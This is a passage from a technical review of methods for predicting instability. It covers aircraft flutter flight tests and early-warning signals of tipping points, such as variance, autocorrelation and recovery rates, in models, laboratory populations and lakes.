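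This calculation does not need a trend, so it can produce a useful estimate from a single test point. The estimate is safe only if the ranges include the model's real errors. If the excitation does not move the critical mode, the data cannot show errors in how the model represents that mode. Lind and Brenner therefore discuss a cautious version that carries uncertainty from earlier test points over to later ones.

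They tested the idea on a simulated F/A-18 fighter descending at Mach 1.2. Their starting model did not account for fuel burn and had 12% too much damping. As the aircraft became lighter, its true flutter pressure fell from 2,360 towards 2,255 pounds per square foot. The flutterometer increased the allowed error in damping from about 15% to 21%, and its predicted flutter pressure stayed below the true value. The critical mode's damping gave little information until minute 17, when the aircraft was already approaching flutter.

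### A wing flown to destruction

The fairest comparison comes from the aerostructures test wing, which was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds, and was made of fibreglass and foam with a carbon-fibre boom at the tip. An F-15 fighter carried it under the fuselage and could fly safely at speeds that would destroy the wing. Piezoelectric patches, which deform when a voltage is applied, shook the wing at 5 to 35 Hz, and three accelerometers in the boom recorded its motion.

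*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) describes 21 test points between Mach 0.50 and 0.83 and between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. At each, the team recorded 30 seconds of response to turbulence and 60 seconds of response to the patches. The wing was lost at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, at an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots. *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) adds that flutter began while the F-15 was accelerating between test points, the phase that Kehoe considered the riskiest.

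The bending mode, which eventually fluttered, responded well enough for a damping estimate at only 15 of the 21 points. The ARMA method was the hardest to apply. Its recordings were very noisy, and the fitted models had six eigenvalues instead of four, so Lind had to decide which to discard.

In one analysis, Lind treated each Mach number separately, using only the data from its three altitudes. The predictions below are true airspeeds in feet per second. A dash means the fitted curve gave an impossible speed, such as a negative or imaginary number.

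| Mach number | Damping | Flutter margin | Envelope function | ARMA | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | – | 732 | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | – | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | – | – | – | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | – | – | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | – | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

The flutterometer was the only method to predict a plausible flutter speed at every Mach number, and its predictions were always slightly low. The other methods needed three good measurements to fit their curves, but at low Mach numbers there were at most two. The flutter margin gave no valid speed until Mach 0.75, but at Mach 0.80 its prediction was almost exactly right.

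The agreement at low Mach numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, and Lind estimated the other reference speeds from a model. In a standard atmosphere, the reference speeds for Mach 0.70 and below correspond to altitudes below sea level. The flutterometer also relied on a model of the wing, so its predictions may be close to the reference speeds partly because of shared assumptions.

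The figures for Mach 0.80 also make the errors look smaller than they were. At a fixed Mach number, true airspeed changes only with temperature, through the speed of sound, so a few feet per second can represent thousands of feet of altitude. In equivalent airspeed, the flutter margin method predicted flutter at about 461 knots, against a reference of 464. Damping gave 495 knots, the envelope function 501 and the ARMA method 507, so these three erred on the unsafe side, by 7% to 9%. The flutterometer gave 413 knots, which was 11% too low.

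Lind's other analysis was closer to how a test team would use the methods. He combined data from different Mach numbers and updated the prediction for 10,000 feet after every test point. With data only from below 350 knots, the four methods that extrapolate from measurements gave scattered predictions, and sometimes no valid speed. Once the data included faster points, all four converged towards 460 knots. Damping extrapolation and the flutter margin did particularly well, while the envelope function and ARMA predictions varied more.

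The reason was that the bending mode's damping showed no downward trend until about 350 knots in this analysis, or 375 in Lind's account of the flutterometer. The warning therefore came 110 to 85 knots before flutter, at 58% to 66% of the flutter dynamic pressure. Under the 15% rule, an aircraft that fluttered at 460 knots could have a design dive speed of at most 400 knots, so its test team would have seen the trend only near the top of the permitted speed range. Frequencies would not have helped much, because the bending and twisting frequencies did not appear to converge until very close to flutter.

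The flutterometer's prediction stayed at about 405 knots after the first test point. At Mach 0.60 and 20,000 feet, the model could account for the data only if the software allowed errors of 4% in stiffness, 2% in the aerodynamic forces and 73% in structural damping. These allowances reduced the predicted flutter speed from 445 to 405 knots. The prediction never rose towards 460 because Lind had set the software to widen the error ranges when necessary but never to narrow them.

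The uncorrected prediction of 445 knots was already too low, so the result does not show that the flutterometer would be safe with a model that overestimates the flutter speed. The team had also abandoned an earlier model in which small changes in mass caused very large changes in the predicted flutter speed. Lind proposes using the flutterometer at low speeds, then relying more on measured trends as the aircraft approaches the flutterometer's limit.

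Results from one small wing can't show which method is best overall, and an earlier comparison on simulated aircraft ranked the methods differently. *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (Dimitriadis and Cooper, 2001) compared five methods on a simple wing and a larger model of a generic four-engined airliner. On the simple wing, Nissim and Gilyard's method, which estimates the equations of motion from measured responses, was the most accurate and needed the least computation. On the airliner model, damping extrapolation and the envelope function were the most reliable, but Dimitriadis and Cooper had been unable to get Nissim and Gilyard's method to work there. In *Comment on Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (2006), they reported that they had since succeeded with Nissim's help. Their original ranking therefore depended partly on how well they could apply each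 method.

### Forecasting from recovery rates

All the methods so far assume that vibrations are small. They can predict where flutter begins, but not whether it will begin gently or with a jump to a large oscillation. Lim and Epureanu address this by measuring how the recovery rate changes with the size of the vibration. They assume that, at amplitude r, the recovery rate is

λ(r) = a(μ_c − μ) + p(r)

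where μ is the control parameter, μ_c is its critical value, a is a constant and p(r) describes the effect of amplitude, which is zero for very small vibrations. Here μ has no connection with the μ of the flutterometer. Engineers give the system a large push, record the amplitude as it decays, and estimate the rate from readings shortly before and after each moment:

λ(r) ≈ (ln r_before − ln r_after) / (2Δt)

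where Δt is the time from the middle of the interval to either reading. They repeat this for at least two values of the control parameter. Then, for each amplitude, they draw a straight line through the rates and find where it reaches zero. At that setting, a vibration of that amplitude would neither grow nor decay.

Suppose small vibrations recover at 0.8 per second at 300 knots and 0.5 per second at 350 knots. A straight line through these rates reaches zero at 433 knots. If vibrations of 4 centimetres recover at 0.5 and 0.2 per second at the same speeds, their line reaches zero at 383 knots. Without flying faster than 350 knots, the engineer can therefore predict that a hard enough push could start a lasting oscillation 50 knots below the speed at which small vibrations become unstable, which is characteristic of a subcritical Hopf bifurcation.

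Lim and Epureanu tested the method on an aluminium beam fixed at one end. An electronic feedback system drove the beam in response to its own motion, which let the researchers create either type of Hopf bifurcation. They measured 16 recoveries at each of 11 feedback settings below the threshold and discarded very small vibrations, which were too noisy. The forecasts closely matched the oscillations they had already measured by taking the beam past the threshold, although the subcritical forecast was slightly off. Once they knew the constant a, they could forecast well from a single setting about halfway to the threshold.

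This was a favourable test because the researchers controlled the parameter precisely, one mode dominated the motion, and they designed the feedback so that p(r) did not depend on the control parameter. On a real wing, the forecast could be wrong if the effect of amplitude changes with airspeed. Lim and Epureanu suggest that gusts could provide the large disturbances in flight. Researchers have since tried this in computer simulations of a wing and forecast both gentle and abrupt flutter. *Sliding-Window Matrix Pencil Method for Whirl Flutter Bifurcation Analysis* (2024) applies the same extrapolation to whirl flutter, an instability in which a propeller or rotor wobbles about its mounting.

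The method also avoids a problem with folds. In the harvesting model, a straight line through the recovery rates for small disturbances predicted collapse at a harvest rate of 3.5 instead of 2.604. If a disaster reduces the population to a density of 4.8, it initially regrows at 1.54 per unit of time when the harvest rate is 1, and at 0.58 when the harvest rate is 2. A line through these two figures reaches zero at 2.604, the correct value. This works because, at any fixed density, growth in this model falls linearly as the harvest rate rises. The drawback is that the disturbance has to kill 46% of the population at the lower harvest rate and 34% at the higher one.

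D'Souza, Epureanu and Pascual (2015), in *Forecasting Bifurcations from Large Perturbation Recoveries in Feedback Ecosystems*, tried the method on two ecological models with added measurement noise. Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018), in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, then tested it on living yeast. Each day they moved a fraction of the cells into fresh food. The control parameter was the dilution factor, where a factor of 1,200 means that one cell in 1,200 is moved. They started populations at different densities and measured their recovery at factors of 1,200 and 1,300.

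The forecast correctly predicted a fold, with collapse at a factor of 1,582. A growth model fitted to the experiments gave about 1,505, and direct observation showed collapse between 1,400 and 1,600. The forecast was 5% above the model's estimate, but it overestimated the remaining distance from the last setting used, 1,300, by more than a third. Ghadami and colleagues warn that accuracy declines with distance from the measured settings, and that too large a push could itself send a system into another state.

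### Newer approaches

Recent work has tried to predict flutter from fewer or noisier measurements. *Global Description of Flutter Dynamics via Koopman Theory* (2025) applies the flutter margin to a simulated system whose eigenvalues change rapidly near flutter. It estimates the eigenvalues with an autoregressive model, and a straight line fitted to the resulting margin predicted the threshold to within 0.225%. The researchers caution that such abrupt flutter is harder to predict from data collected far from the threshold.

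Kim proposes estimating damping at speeds that nobody has flown. The method uses sensor data from one flight condition to calculate how much artificial damping would put the wing on the flutter threshold at another dynamic pressure, which gives the wing's own damping there. Kim demonstrates the method on a simulated wing with four flaps, so the results do not show how well it would work with the weak excitation and noise that affected Lind's data.

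Other methods use pattern recognition. In *Prediction of flutter onset by an LSTM neural network*, Pešek and Schumann (2025) trained a network on measured responses of an aerofoil. *Precursors to flutter instability by an intermittency route* looks for irregular bursts of vibration in wind-tunnel recordings made before flutter begins.

In a wind tunnel, engineers can also avoid extrapolation by temporarily making the wing more stable. In *Experimental investigation of flutter boundary with controlled vibration levels*, Sodja, Roizner and colleagues first found a reference flutter speed by raising the airspeed until a wing segment's vibrations grew. They then stabilised the segment and used the Parametric Flutter Margin method, which identifies the original wing's flutter conditions from measurements on the stabilised one. This keeps the vibrations under control, but engineers have to modify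 the structure and know exactly how the modification affects it.

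## How slower recovery raises variance and autocorrelation

Researchers studying lakes and ocean currents rely mostly on natural disturbances, as Dryden's engineers did with turbulence, because they can rarely disturb a lake deliberately and can never do so with an ocean current. Each storm or bad breeding season pushes the system slightly away from rest, and it begins to recover before the next push. If recovery is slow, the effects of successive pushes accumulate. The system then moves further from rest, which raises its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation.

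### Inferring the recovery rate from noise

Adding noise to the simplest stable system gives

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where x is the distance from rest, λ is the recovery rate and σ is the strength of the noise. The term dW is a random push during the short time dt. It has a mean of zero and a variance of dt, and it is unrelated to earlier pushes.

The variance V depends on a balance between recovery and noise. During dt, recovery reduces x² by 2λx² dt. The random push increases x² by σ² dt on average, because pushes towards and away from rest otherwise cancel out. Therefore

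dV/dt = σ² − 2λV

and the variance settles where the two terms are equal:

V = σ²/(2λ)

For the autocorrelation, consider two measurements separated by a time Δt. By the second measurement, the original displacement x has shrunk to xe^(−λΔt), and new noise has pushed the system somewhere else. Multiplying the two measurements together and averaging removes the new noise, which is unrelated to x, and leaves Ve^(−λΔt). Dividing by V gives the autocorrelation:

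ρ = e^(−λΔt)

Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0.25 per day and someone measures the system once a day. The variance rises fourfold, from 0.5σ² to 2σ², and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. As λ approaches zero, the formulas give an infinite variance and an autocorrelation of 1, but before then a real system leaves the range where the linear equation holds.

The sampling interval affects how easy the change is to see. The autocorrelation in this example would rise only from almost zero to 0.08 with measurements every ten days, and from 0.990 to 0.997 with measurements every 15 minutes.

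An observer can also invert the second formula to get λ = −ln(ρ)/Δt. This does not require knowing the noise strength σ, whereas doubling σ quadruples the variance even if stability is unchanged. *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping* (2011) combines the two measures, using the autocorrelation to find λ and then the variance to find the noise strength, σ² = 2λV. Together, λ and σ still cannot show how soon the system is likely to tip, because the linear equation contains no threshold.

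### Extrapolating to the threshold

The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = μ − x²

For positive μ, it has a stable state at x = √μ and an unstable state at x = −√μ, which meet and vanish at μ = 0. At the stable state, the right-hand side has a slope of −2√μ, so the recovery rate is λ = 2√μ.

If μ falls from 1 to 0.25, the recovery rate λ falls from 2 to 1. A straight line through these two values reaches zero at μ = −0.5, well after the stable state has disappeared. The square of the recovery rate, λ² = 4μ, is linear in μ, so a line through its values of 4 and 1 reaches zero at the true threshold, μ = 0.

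Near a Hopf bifurcation, λ itself falls linearly, so squaring it causes an error in the other direction. The table compares the two cases as μ falls towards a threshold at zero.

| Bifurcation | λ at μ = 1 | λ at μ = 0.25 | Threshold from a line through λ | Threshold from a line through λ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, λ = 2√μ | 2 | 1 | −0.5 (too late) | 0 |
| Hopf, λ = μ | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 (too early) |

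In 2010, Thompson and Sieber illustrated a straight-line extrapolation of the recovery rate for climate tipping. At a fold, the recovery rate is linear in the resting position, since λ = 2x, but not in the control parameter.

Squaring the recovery rates also improves the forecast for the harvested population. A line through the squared rates at harvest rates of 1 and 2 reaches zero at 2.58, close to the true collapse point of 2.604. A line through the unsquared rates reaches zero at 3.5.

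*On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) describes how to apply the method to a single record by estimating the autocorrelation in successive periods, converting it to λ², and finding when a straight line through the results reaches zero. This assumes that the control parameter drifts at a steady rate. It also assumes that λ² is proportional to the remaining distance to the fold, which is generally true only close to it. Ben-Yami et al. (2024) show that methods for predicting a tipping time fail when their assumptions about the system are wrong.

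The same distinction applies to variance. Since V is proportional to 1/λ, halving the distance to a fold raises the variance by about 41%, while halving the distance to a Hopf bifurcation doubles it. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, fits the curve

V = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

where u is the control parameter, u_c is the estimated threshold, and γ should be ½ for a fold and 1 for a Hopf bifurcation. The method issues a warning only if this curve fits the data much better than a straight line at three successive settings. Masuda tested it on simulated systems, running each one 100 times, with 100 readings at each of up to 50 settings.

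| Simulated system | Runs with a warning | True threshold | Estimated threshold (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable states, fold | 100% | 3.079 | 3.010 ± 0.299 |
| Harvested population, fold | 99% | 2.604 | 2.548 ± 0.085 |
| Consumer and resource, Hopf | 100% | 2.6 | 2.379 ± 0.118 |
| Two stable states, correlated noise and unevenly spaced settings | 99% | 3.079 | 3.687 ± 3.859 |

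The method was much better at detecting an approaching threshold than at locating it. In the two-state system, the earliest warnings came with threshold estimates well below the true value. The fitted γ varied too much to distinguish a fold from a Hopf bifurcation, so an observer would need other evidence to choose the right extrapolation. Masuda did not test the method on real data, noting that there is little experimental evidence of variance diverging near tipping points.

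### How oscillation distorts autocorrelation

A system approaching a Hopf bifurcation swings as it recovers, so its autocorrelation contains a cosine:

ρ = e^(−λΔt) cos(ω₀Δt)

where ω₀ is the frequency of the swing. Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020), in *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, use this formula to explain why some studies found rising autocorrelation before oscillations began and others found the opposite.

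Suppose a population swings with a period of ten days while its recovery rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05 per day. With daily counts, the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.66 to 0.77. Counts every five days are half a period apart, so a peak tends to follow a trough, and the autocorrelation falls from −0.37 to −0.78. With counts every two and a half days, the autocorrelation stays at zero.

Even the daily counts give the wrong recovery rate if the observer ignores the oscillation. For an autocorrelation of 0.77, the formula λ = −ln(ρ)/Δt gives 0.26 per day, five times the true rate. At the threshold, the autocorrelation would be 0.81 and the formula would still give 0.21 per day.

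Bury and colleagues recommend calculating the autocorrelation at several lags. Another option is to fit a model that allows for oscillation, as flutter engineers do with the ARMA method. One such model is vector autoregression, which predicts several variables from the earlier values of all of them and so yields complex eigenvalues. Hobden and colleagues describe earlier studies by others that applied this method to systems approaching a Hopf bifurcation. The frequency hardly changed, but the real part of the eigenvalues rose towards zero, which gave a clear warning.

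### The standard procedure

Most studies look for a trend in variance or autocorrelation without trying to locate the threshold. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the usual procedure and demonstrated it on a simulated harvested population. They raised the harvest rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970.

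The analysis first excluded all data after the collapse. The remaining measurements had to be evenly spaced in time, because autocorrelation compares each value with the one before it. Filling gaps by interpolation can create false correlations, since each interpolated value depends on its neighbours.

Next they removed the long-term trend by subtracting a smooth curve with a bandwidth of 10% of the record. Without this step, a trend can look like slow recovery. For example, adding a slope that rises by 3.5 standard deviations across the window to independent readings doubles their variance and raises their lag-1 autocorrelation from zero to about 0.5. The harvested population declines faster and faster as it approaches collapse, so the slope alone could make both indicators rise.

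Subtracting a smooth curve can also remove too much. With a narrow bandwidth, the curve follows the fluctuations, so subtracting it removes the slow movements the analyst wants to measure. In Dakos and colleagues' data, some narrow bandwidths turned the upward trend in standard deviation into a downward one.

The analyst then calculates the indicators in a window that slides along the record. Dakos and colleagues used windows of 485 points, half the record, and moved them forward one point at a time. A long window gives more precise estimates but blurs changes over time. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also describe windows that grow from a fixed starting point, but the early, stable years in these windows can mask a late change.

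For a short window, sampling error is large. George, Kachhara and Ambika (2021), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems*, give the standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from N points as

√((1 − ρ²)/(N − 3))

and describe it as a lower bound. With 50 points, the error is 0.14 when ρ is 0.37, and 0.09 when ρ is 0.78. A fall in λ from 1 to 0.25 would probably be visible, since the autocorrelation changes by 0.41. A fall from 1 to 0.8 would change it by only 0.08, less than one standard error.

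This error also affects extrapolation. In the fold example, suppose the observer knows λ exactly at μ = 1 but estimates it at μ = 0.25 from 50 readings, one per unit of time. Even with the correct formula, the observer will estimate the threshold as 0.15 if the measured autocorrelation is one standard error too high, and as −0.6 if it is one standard error too low.

Estimates of the variance are also imprecise, and they get less precise as the system slows. When the autocorrelation is 0.78, 50 readings give about as precise an estimate of the variance as 12 independent ones would, so the standard error is roughly 40% of the variance.

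Kendall's τ summarises the trend in an indicator. It is the number of pairs of values that rise over time minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. For the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.43, 0.52, 0.60, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. It ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Dakos and colleagues obtained a τ of 0.94 for the autocorrelation of their detrended data.

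A high τ is weaker evidence of a trend than it seems because neighbouring windows share most of their data. The 970 points give 486 windows, but only two that do not overlap. If the 486 values were independent, τ would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and even a τ of 0.1 would look significant. But because the windows overlap, a single run of unusually large fluctuations raises hundreds of neighbouring values together.

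Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall’s τ*, measured this effect by simulating 400 records of a population at a constant harvest rate, so that any trend was due to chance. τ exceeded a certain value in one record in ten when the window covered 5% of the record, and in four in ten when it covered half of it. They also simulated a population moving towards collapse. With at least 2,000 observations, τ tended to be positive. With 200 or fewer, after detrending, its values were spread almost evenly around zero, so noise hid the loss of stability.

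The choice of window can change an indicator's trend. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, researchers sampled populations every three days and mainly used 15-day windows. With 30-day windows, which left only ten observations for the first half of the experiment, many indicators fell over time instead of rising. The researchers thought these results might be unreliable.

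To judge whether a trend could be due to chance, Dakos and colleagues fitted an ARMA model to the detrended data and used it to simulate 1,000 surrogate records with similar correlations but no change in stability. They then calculated τ for each surrogate as they had for the original. At most one surrogate had as strong a trend in autocorrelation as the original, but 7.3% had as strong a trend in standard deviation. The trend in standard deviation before the collapse would therefore not have been significant at the conventional 5% level.

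The trend in autocorrelation was significant in every combination tested, with windows from 25% to 75% of the record and many smoothing bandwidths. This check matters because an analyst who can choose among hundreds of combinations can easily find one that produces a trend.

Chen and colleagues recommend a modified Mann–Kendall test as a faster alternative to surrogates. It estimates from the record itself how much the overlap between windows widens the range of τ expected by chance. In their simulations, the test remained accurate when windows overlapped heavily, whereas the ordinary test detected trends too often.

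Neither test can show what caused the trend. Masuda simulated a system with a constant recovery rate and steadily growing noise. The average τ for its variance was 0.87, compared with 0.68 for a harvested population approaching collapse. Masuda's method gave no false warnings in 100 runs of this system because the system's variance rose in a straight line. If the noise grew in a different pattern, the variance could curve and trigger a false warning.

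### Spectra, skewness and flickering

A power spectrum uses correlations at every lag. Before a fold, it is proportional to

σ²/(ω² + λ²)

where ω is frequency. As λ falls, slow fluctuations grow much more than fast ones. This is called spectral reddening, because red light has the lowest frequency in the visible spectrum. One measure is the ratio of power at 0.05 cycles per measurement to power at 0.5. When λ falls from 1 to 0.25 in the daily example, the ratio rises from about 4 to 25.

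Before a Hopf bifurcation, the spectrum develops a narrowing peak at the frequency of the coming oscillation, the same feature Dryden's engineers measured. Bury and colleagues use the height of the highest peak as a warning signal for both fold and Hopf bifurcations. This height is proportional to 1/λ², so it rises sixteenfold when the variance rises fourfold. They also compare the spectrum's shape with the theoretical shape for each bifurcation, which gives a clue to the right extrapolation.

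In another simulated population under rising harvest, the noise was proportional to population size, so it weakened as the population declined and the variance showed no consistent trend. Each signal's score was the chance that it ranked a run approaching a bifurcation above a stable one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The spectral peak scored 0.83 and the variance 0.53. Well before the collapse, the spectrum's shape correctly indicated a fold in 98 of 100 runs. The theoretical shapes are derived for small, uncorrelated noise and slow change, so correlated noise could produce a misleading match.

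Skewness measures whether fluctuations extend further to one side of the mean than the other. Near a fold, the restoring force is weaker on the side facing the unstable state, so excursions in that direction last longer. In the harvested population, these excursions are to low density, so skewness should become more negative. Skewness did become more negative in Dakos and colleagues' data, but 80% of surrogates showed as strong a trend. With 50 independent readings, skewness has a standard error of about 0.33, which can easily hide a modest change.

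If the noise is strong, a system may flicker, jumping to the other stable state and back several times before it stays there. Dakos and colleagues simulated flickering in a population over 10,000 time steps, and visits to the low-density state became more frequent after step 2,000. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000, then fell because the population was spending most of its time in the low state. A record of only the last part of the simulation would therefore show a falling standard deviation.

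Several methods test directly for two stable states. Potential analysis, for example, uses the time a system spends at each value to reconstruct a landscape in which stable states are valleys. Two valleys are good evidence that another state exists, which a rise in variance cannot provide. But the method can detect only states the system has already visited, so the warning may come too late to prevent the first jump.

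### Allowing for changing or correlated noise

Changes in noise can hide a loss of stability as well as imitate one. In *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) simulated a system approaching a fold while its noise strength σ fell from 0.2 to 0.06. This reduced σ² by a factor of 11, so the variance could exceed its initial value only after the distance to the fold had shrunk more than 120-fold. Variance fell during most of the approach, while autocorrelation rose.

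Their method estimates recovery and noise separately. For each value of x, they average the change in x over the next short time step Δt and divide by Δt. This average is the drift, the part of the motion that remains when the random pushes cancel out. Its slope at the resting state is −λ. They also average the square of the change and divide by Δt, which gives σ², because over a short enough step the random push is much larger than the recovery. In the simulation, they correctly found that both the recovery rate and the noise were falling.

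The method also works with several variables. In a simulated plankton community, the prey was losing stability, but the predators fluctuated more slowly, so a standard technique for reducing the data to one variable would have tracked the predators. Morr and colleagues detected the prey's loss of stability by estimating both recovery rates.

These estimates need a lot of data. Morr and colleagues used 1,000 readings per window for the single variable and 5,000 for the plankton. Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, also separated drift from noise. They found that the indicators generally rose before a transition, but their uncertainty became large as the transition approached.

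Morr and colleagues assume that successive random pushes are unrelated, although other researchers have extended such methods to correlated noise. Weather often violates this assumption, since a warm month tends to follow another warm month. If the noise has its own memory, which fades at a rate θ, the autocorrelation becomes

ρ = (θe^(−λΔt) − λe^(−θΔt))/(θ − λ)

With λ fixed at 1 per day and daily measurements, lowering θ from 5 to 0.5 per day raises the autocorrelation from 0.46 to 0.85. The increase comes from more persistent disturbances, while the system remains as stable as before. Swapping λ and θ leaves the formula unchanged, so an analyst who estimates both rates from the autocorrelation cannot tell which belongs to the system and which to the noise. An independent record of the disturbances, such as temperature or rainfall, could show which is which.

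Random measurement error also lowers the measured autocorrelation, halving it when the error has the same variance as the system's fluctuations. Dakos and colleagues fitted a model that estimates this error separately and lets the autocorrelation change over time. A simple version, which predicted each value from the previous one, showed a clear trend, with a τ of 0.74. A more flexible version, which used the previous three values, gave a τ of only 0.16 for the same data.

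### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Researchers can also train a neural network to recognize patterns that precede a transition. They simulate many systems, some approaching a threshold and some not, and the network learns to tell the two groups apart. It can combine features that no single indicator measures, but it can only learn from the kinds of system and noise in the simulations.

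In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained such classifiers to recognise flickering. They used randomly chosen polynomial equations to generate 2,000 records with flickering and 2,000 without, and gave the network both the raw record and its variance over time. They then tested it on six equations not used in training. In half of the test runs, the system flickered as it approached a threshold. In the other half, the noise temporarily grew stronger but the system did not approach a threshold. Variance rose in both halves and usually distinguished them no better than chance, while the classifier did much better on all six equations.

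On real data, the network detected flickering in the body temperatures of two dormice before hibernation and in an Ethiopian sediment record from before the region became drier several thousand years ago. It missed flickering in two other dormouse records, possibly because the training data did not include temperature spikes with similar spacing. The researchers also lengthened the real records by interpolation to match the network's input size, which adds correlations that were not in the original measurements.

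## Tests on laboratory populations and lakes

Simulations can show only that a signal works for the equations and noise the researchers chose. To test the signals on living things, biologists have pushed laboratory populations of water fleas, yeast and cyanobacteria towards a threshold and measured them as they approached it. They have done the same outdoors with whole lakes. Other researchers have tested the signals on existing records from routine lake monitoring, where the signals have performed much worse.

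### Laboratory populations

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gave water fleas less and less food until the populations died out. Four statistical indicators showed evidence of the approaching threshold as early as 110 days beforehand, or about eight generations. Composite indices improved the predictions. But the signals were less reliable without reference populations for comparison, because the starving populations had already been changing before their food began to decline, and it was hard to separate those changes from the effects of hunger.

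Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, point out that the water fleas probably went through a transcritical bifurcation, at which the equilibrium population shrinks smoothly to zero. Falling numbers might therefore have been enough warning. An indirect signal is more necessary at a fold, where a population can collapse while its numbers are still fairly high. Also, no one had located the water fleas' threshold directly by experiment.

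Dai and colleagues designed an experiment around a fold that they could locate. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell benefits from sugar that its neighbours release. Growth per cell was about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. As in the later yeast experiment by Ghadami and colleagues, the control parameter was the dilution factor, which works like a daily death rate. Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities and used eight dilution factors. At factors from 500 to 1,600, dense cultures settled at a stable density and sparse ones died out. As the factor rose, the stable density fell and the minimum density for survival rose, until the two met at the fold. Beyond the fold, every culture died out.

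At each dilution factor, they waited for at least 46 populations to settle and then followed them for five days. The standard deviation began to rise substantially at a factor of about 1,000 and eventually more than doubled. Above 1,200, the autocorrelation time, which is the reciprocal of the recovery rate, rose from less than two days to more than a week, so the recovery rate fell by more than 70%. With constant noise, a fall of that size should roughly double the standard deviation, which is consistent with the measured rise. Skewness showed no consistent trend, although it had changed as expected in some earlier experiments. Simulations suggested that 46 populations were too few to reveal a change in skewness.

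The yeast results give no lead time in days, because each population stayed at one dilution factor, but they show that the standard deviation started to rise at roughly 60% of the dilution factor at which the populations collapsed. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues added salt for one day to cultures at dilution factors of 250, 500, 750 and 825. Cultures at the lower factors recovered and those at the higher ones died out. So a large shock could destroy a population at a dilution factor where its ordinary fluctuations had not yet grown noticeably.

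The indicators in these two experiments came from natural fluctuations. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues instead disturbed a culture of cyanobacteria and timed its recovery, much as a flight-test crew raps a control surface and watches the vibration die away. Strong light harms these cells, but a dense culture shades itself, so it can survive a light level that kills a sparse one. Recovery slowed as the light approached the critical level. This is the most direct laboratory evidence of critical slowing down, because it does not depend on the strength of the natural noise. Dai and colleagues consider it a weakness that the position of the threshold came from a model rather than an experiment.

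Even direct measurements become difficult close to a threshold. In their yeast experiments, Ghadami and colleagues found that the signal gets weaker relative to the noise near the threshold, and that they had to watch a population for longer to tell whether it was stable.

Some researchers have also looked for warning signs in body size, body form and behaviour. Clements and Ozgul (2016, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*) fed a single-celled predator about 300 prey a day for 18 days, then changed the supply in four ways. Adding body size to the usual signals improved their predictions of collapse. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025, *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*) gradually introduced a pollutant to populations of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism. The organisms first swam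 more slowly, then their body form changed, and then their numbers changed. These signs do not depend on critical slowing down, so they might also appear when a population declines without crossing a bifurcation. However, using them requires knowing how the particular species responds to stress.

Experiments with rising temperature have given mixed results. In *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016) put growth rates measured in the laboratory into a model, which slowed down near an experimentally tested temperature threshold. Slowing in a model is weaker evidence than slowing in the animals. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, researchers tried to predict a parasite outbreak that warming would cause, and the signals failed. Many earlier studies of epidemics had looked for signals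 only after an outbreak. The short windows of data may partly explain the failure, but health authorities would often have no more than that.

### Adding predators to Peter Lake

Researchers built an earthen dike between two basins of a Michigan lake, creating Peter Lake and Paul Lake. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) describe changing the food web in Peter Lake over three summers while leaving Paul Lake alone.

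At the start, small fish dominated Peter Lake, which held only about 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator of small fish. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass then bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young. As the bass increased, the number of small fish fell, and the survivors spent more time hiding near the shore. Since small fish eat zooplankton, larger zooplankton became more common in open water and grazed more heavily on algae. By August 2010 Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake, where bass had been dominant all along.

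Carpenter and colleagues mainly measured chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae the water contains. They sampled it daily and also recorded it every five minutes with floating sensors. They calculated variance and autocorrelation over the previous 28 days, so every value used only data available at the time. For much of 2009 and early 2010, variance was higher in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake. The estimated recovery rate was close to zero in July 2009, about 13 months before the two food webs had become similar. The five-minute readings showed the expected shift from fast to slow fluctuations.

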